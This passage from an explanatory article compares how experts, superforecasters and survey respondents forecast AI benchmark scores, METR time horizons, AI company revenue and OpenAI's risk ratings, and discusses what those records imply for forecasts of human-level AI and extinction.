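The set was also small. A commenter under the institute's article pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI models. Each additional solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The forecast was clearly too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% probably overstates the experts' error.

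The second result concerns METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When LEAP's eighth wave began on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for the end of the year:

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than 80% of the increase that experts expected by December.

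The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. But METR's chart rises in steps, because the record changes only when METR publishes a measurement of a better model. So 3.4 hours could still be close to the final figure if several months pass without a new record. The public's median was already too low in May.

These are only two questions, both about software. In earlier work from September 2025, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's progress on three other benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

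### The AI Digest survey

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, had a better record. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through the site's newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than ESPAI's respondents did.

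Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Quantity | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
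| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Survey respondents underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld and, above all, revenue. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but a later correction to that result doubled the forecast's error.

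The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with a previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement generally guessed too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high, so the combined median fell in between.

Faulty problems may partly explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the median forecast. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, below the median forecast.

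Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. By the end of 2024 the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the 30% as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The respondents' reasoning is better evidence of a mistake, because many didn't expect models to give meaningful help to non-experts, and Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 appears to do so. The Brier score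 for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three forecasts are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

Roughly 40% of respondents also gave usable ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average over all seven quantities was about 77%, close to the 80% expected if these respondents were well calibrated.

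### Whether experts forecast better than others

There is little evidence so far that experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters. The two groups' median forecasts for the time horizon differed by six minutes, and both groups erred in the same direction on the institute's earlier benchmarks. The institute finds that the groups usually agree, and that when they disagree, experts tend to expect more progress. If AI keeps beating forecasts, this tendency will improve the experts' scores, whether or not it comes from knowing more about the technology.

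The public's forecast of the time horizon has been slightly less accurate, but one question is weak evidence of which group forecasts better. The groups' predicted dates for 80% success on eight-hour tasks are much further apart, so that question will be a clearer test.

Practice at forecasting seems to help. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 questions on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with good records. The site's forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Their lead was smaller on the 56 questions about AI, at 0.88 points compared with 1.25 for all questions. AI may be unusually hard to predict, or these particular questions may just have been harder.

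### What a good record says about HLMI and extinction

Levermore thinks the 2016 results are a reason to trust the experts' longer-range forecasts slightly more, because skill at forecasting one subject often carries over to others. But he knows of no evidence that people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

The AI Digest survey offers a rough test of whether benchmark accuracy can show whose HLMI date to trust. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group forecast the research benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. If people with very different HLMI dates predict next year's scores equally well, the accuracy of those predictions can't show who is right about HLMI. People can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree about how much those results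 matter for real work.

The recent underestimates don't show that HLMI will also come sooner than researchers expect, though it may. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics. If AI reached 99 of 100 necessary skills ten years early and the last one ten years late, the forecasts would be far too cautious on average, but HLMI would still arrive later than predicted.

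Short-term records are even less useful for judging forecasts of extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Forecasters can evidently disagree eightfold about extinction while nearly agreeing about next year's benchmarks. In the same study, answers from members of the public differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, so some of these numbers may hardly be forecasts.

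Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. If it survives the century, someone who put the risk at 10% will have a Brier score of 0.01, and someone who put it at 1% will have a score of 0.0001. The second score is better, but both people thought survival was more likely than extinction, so the difference would hardly show who had judged the risk correctly.
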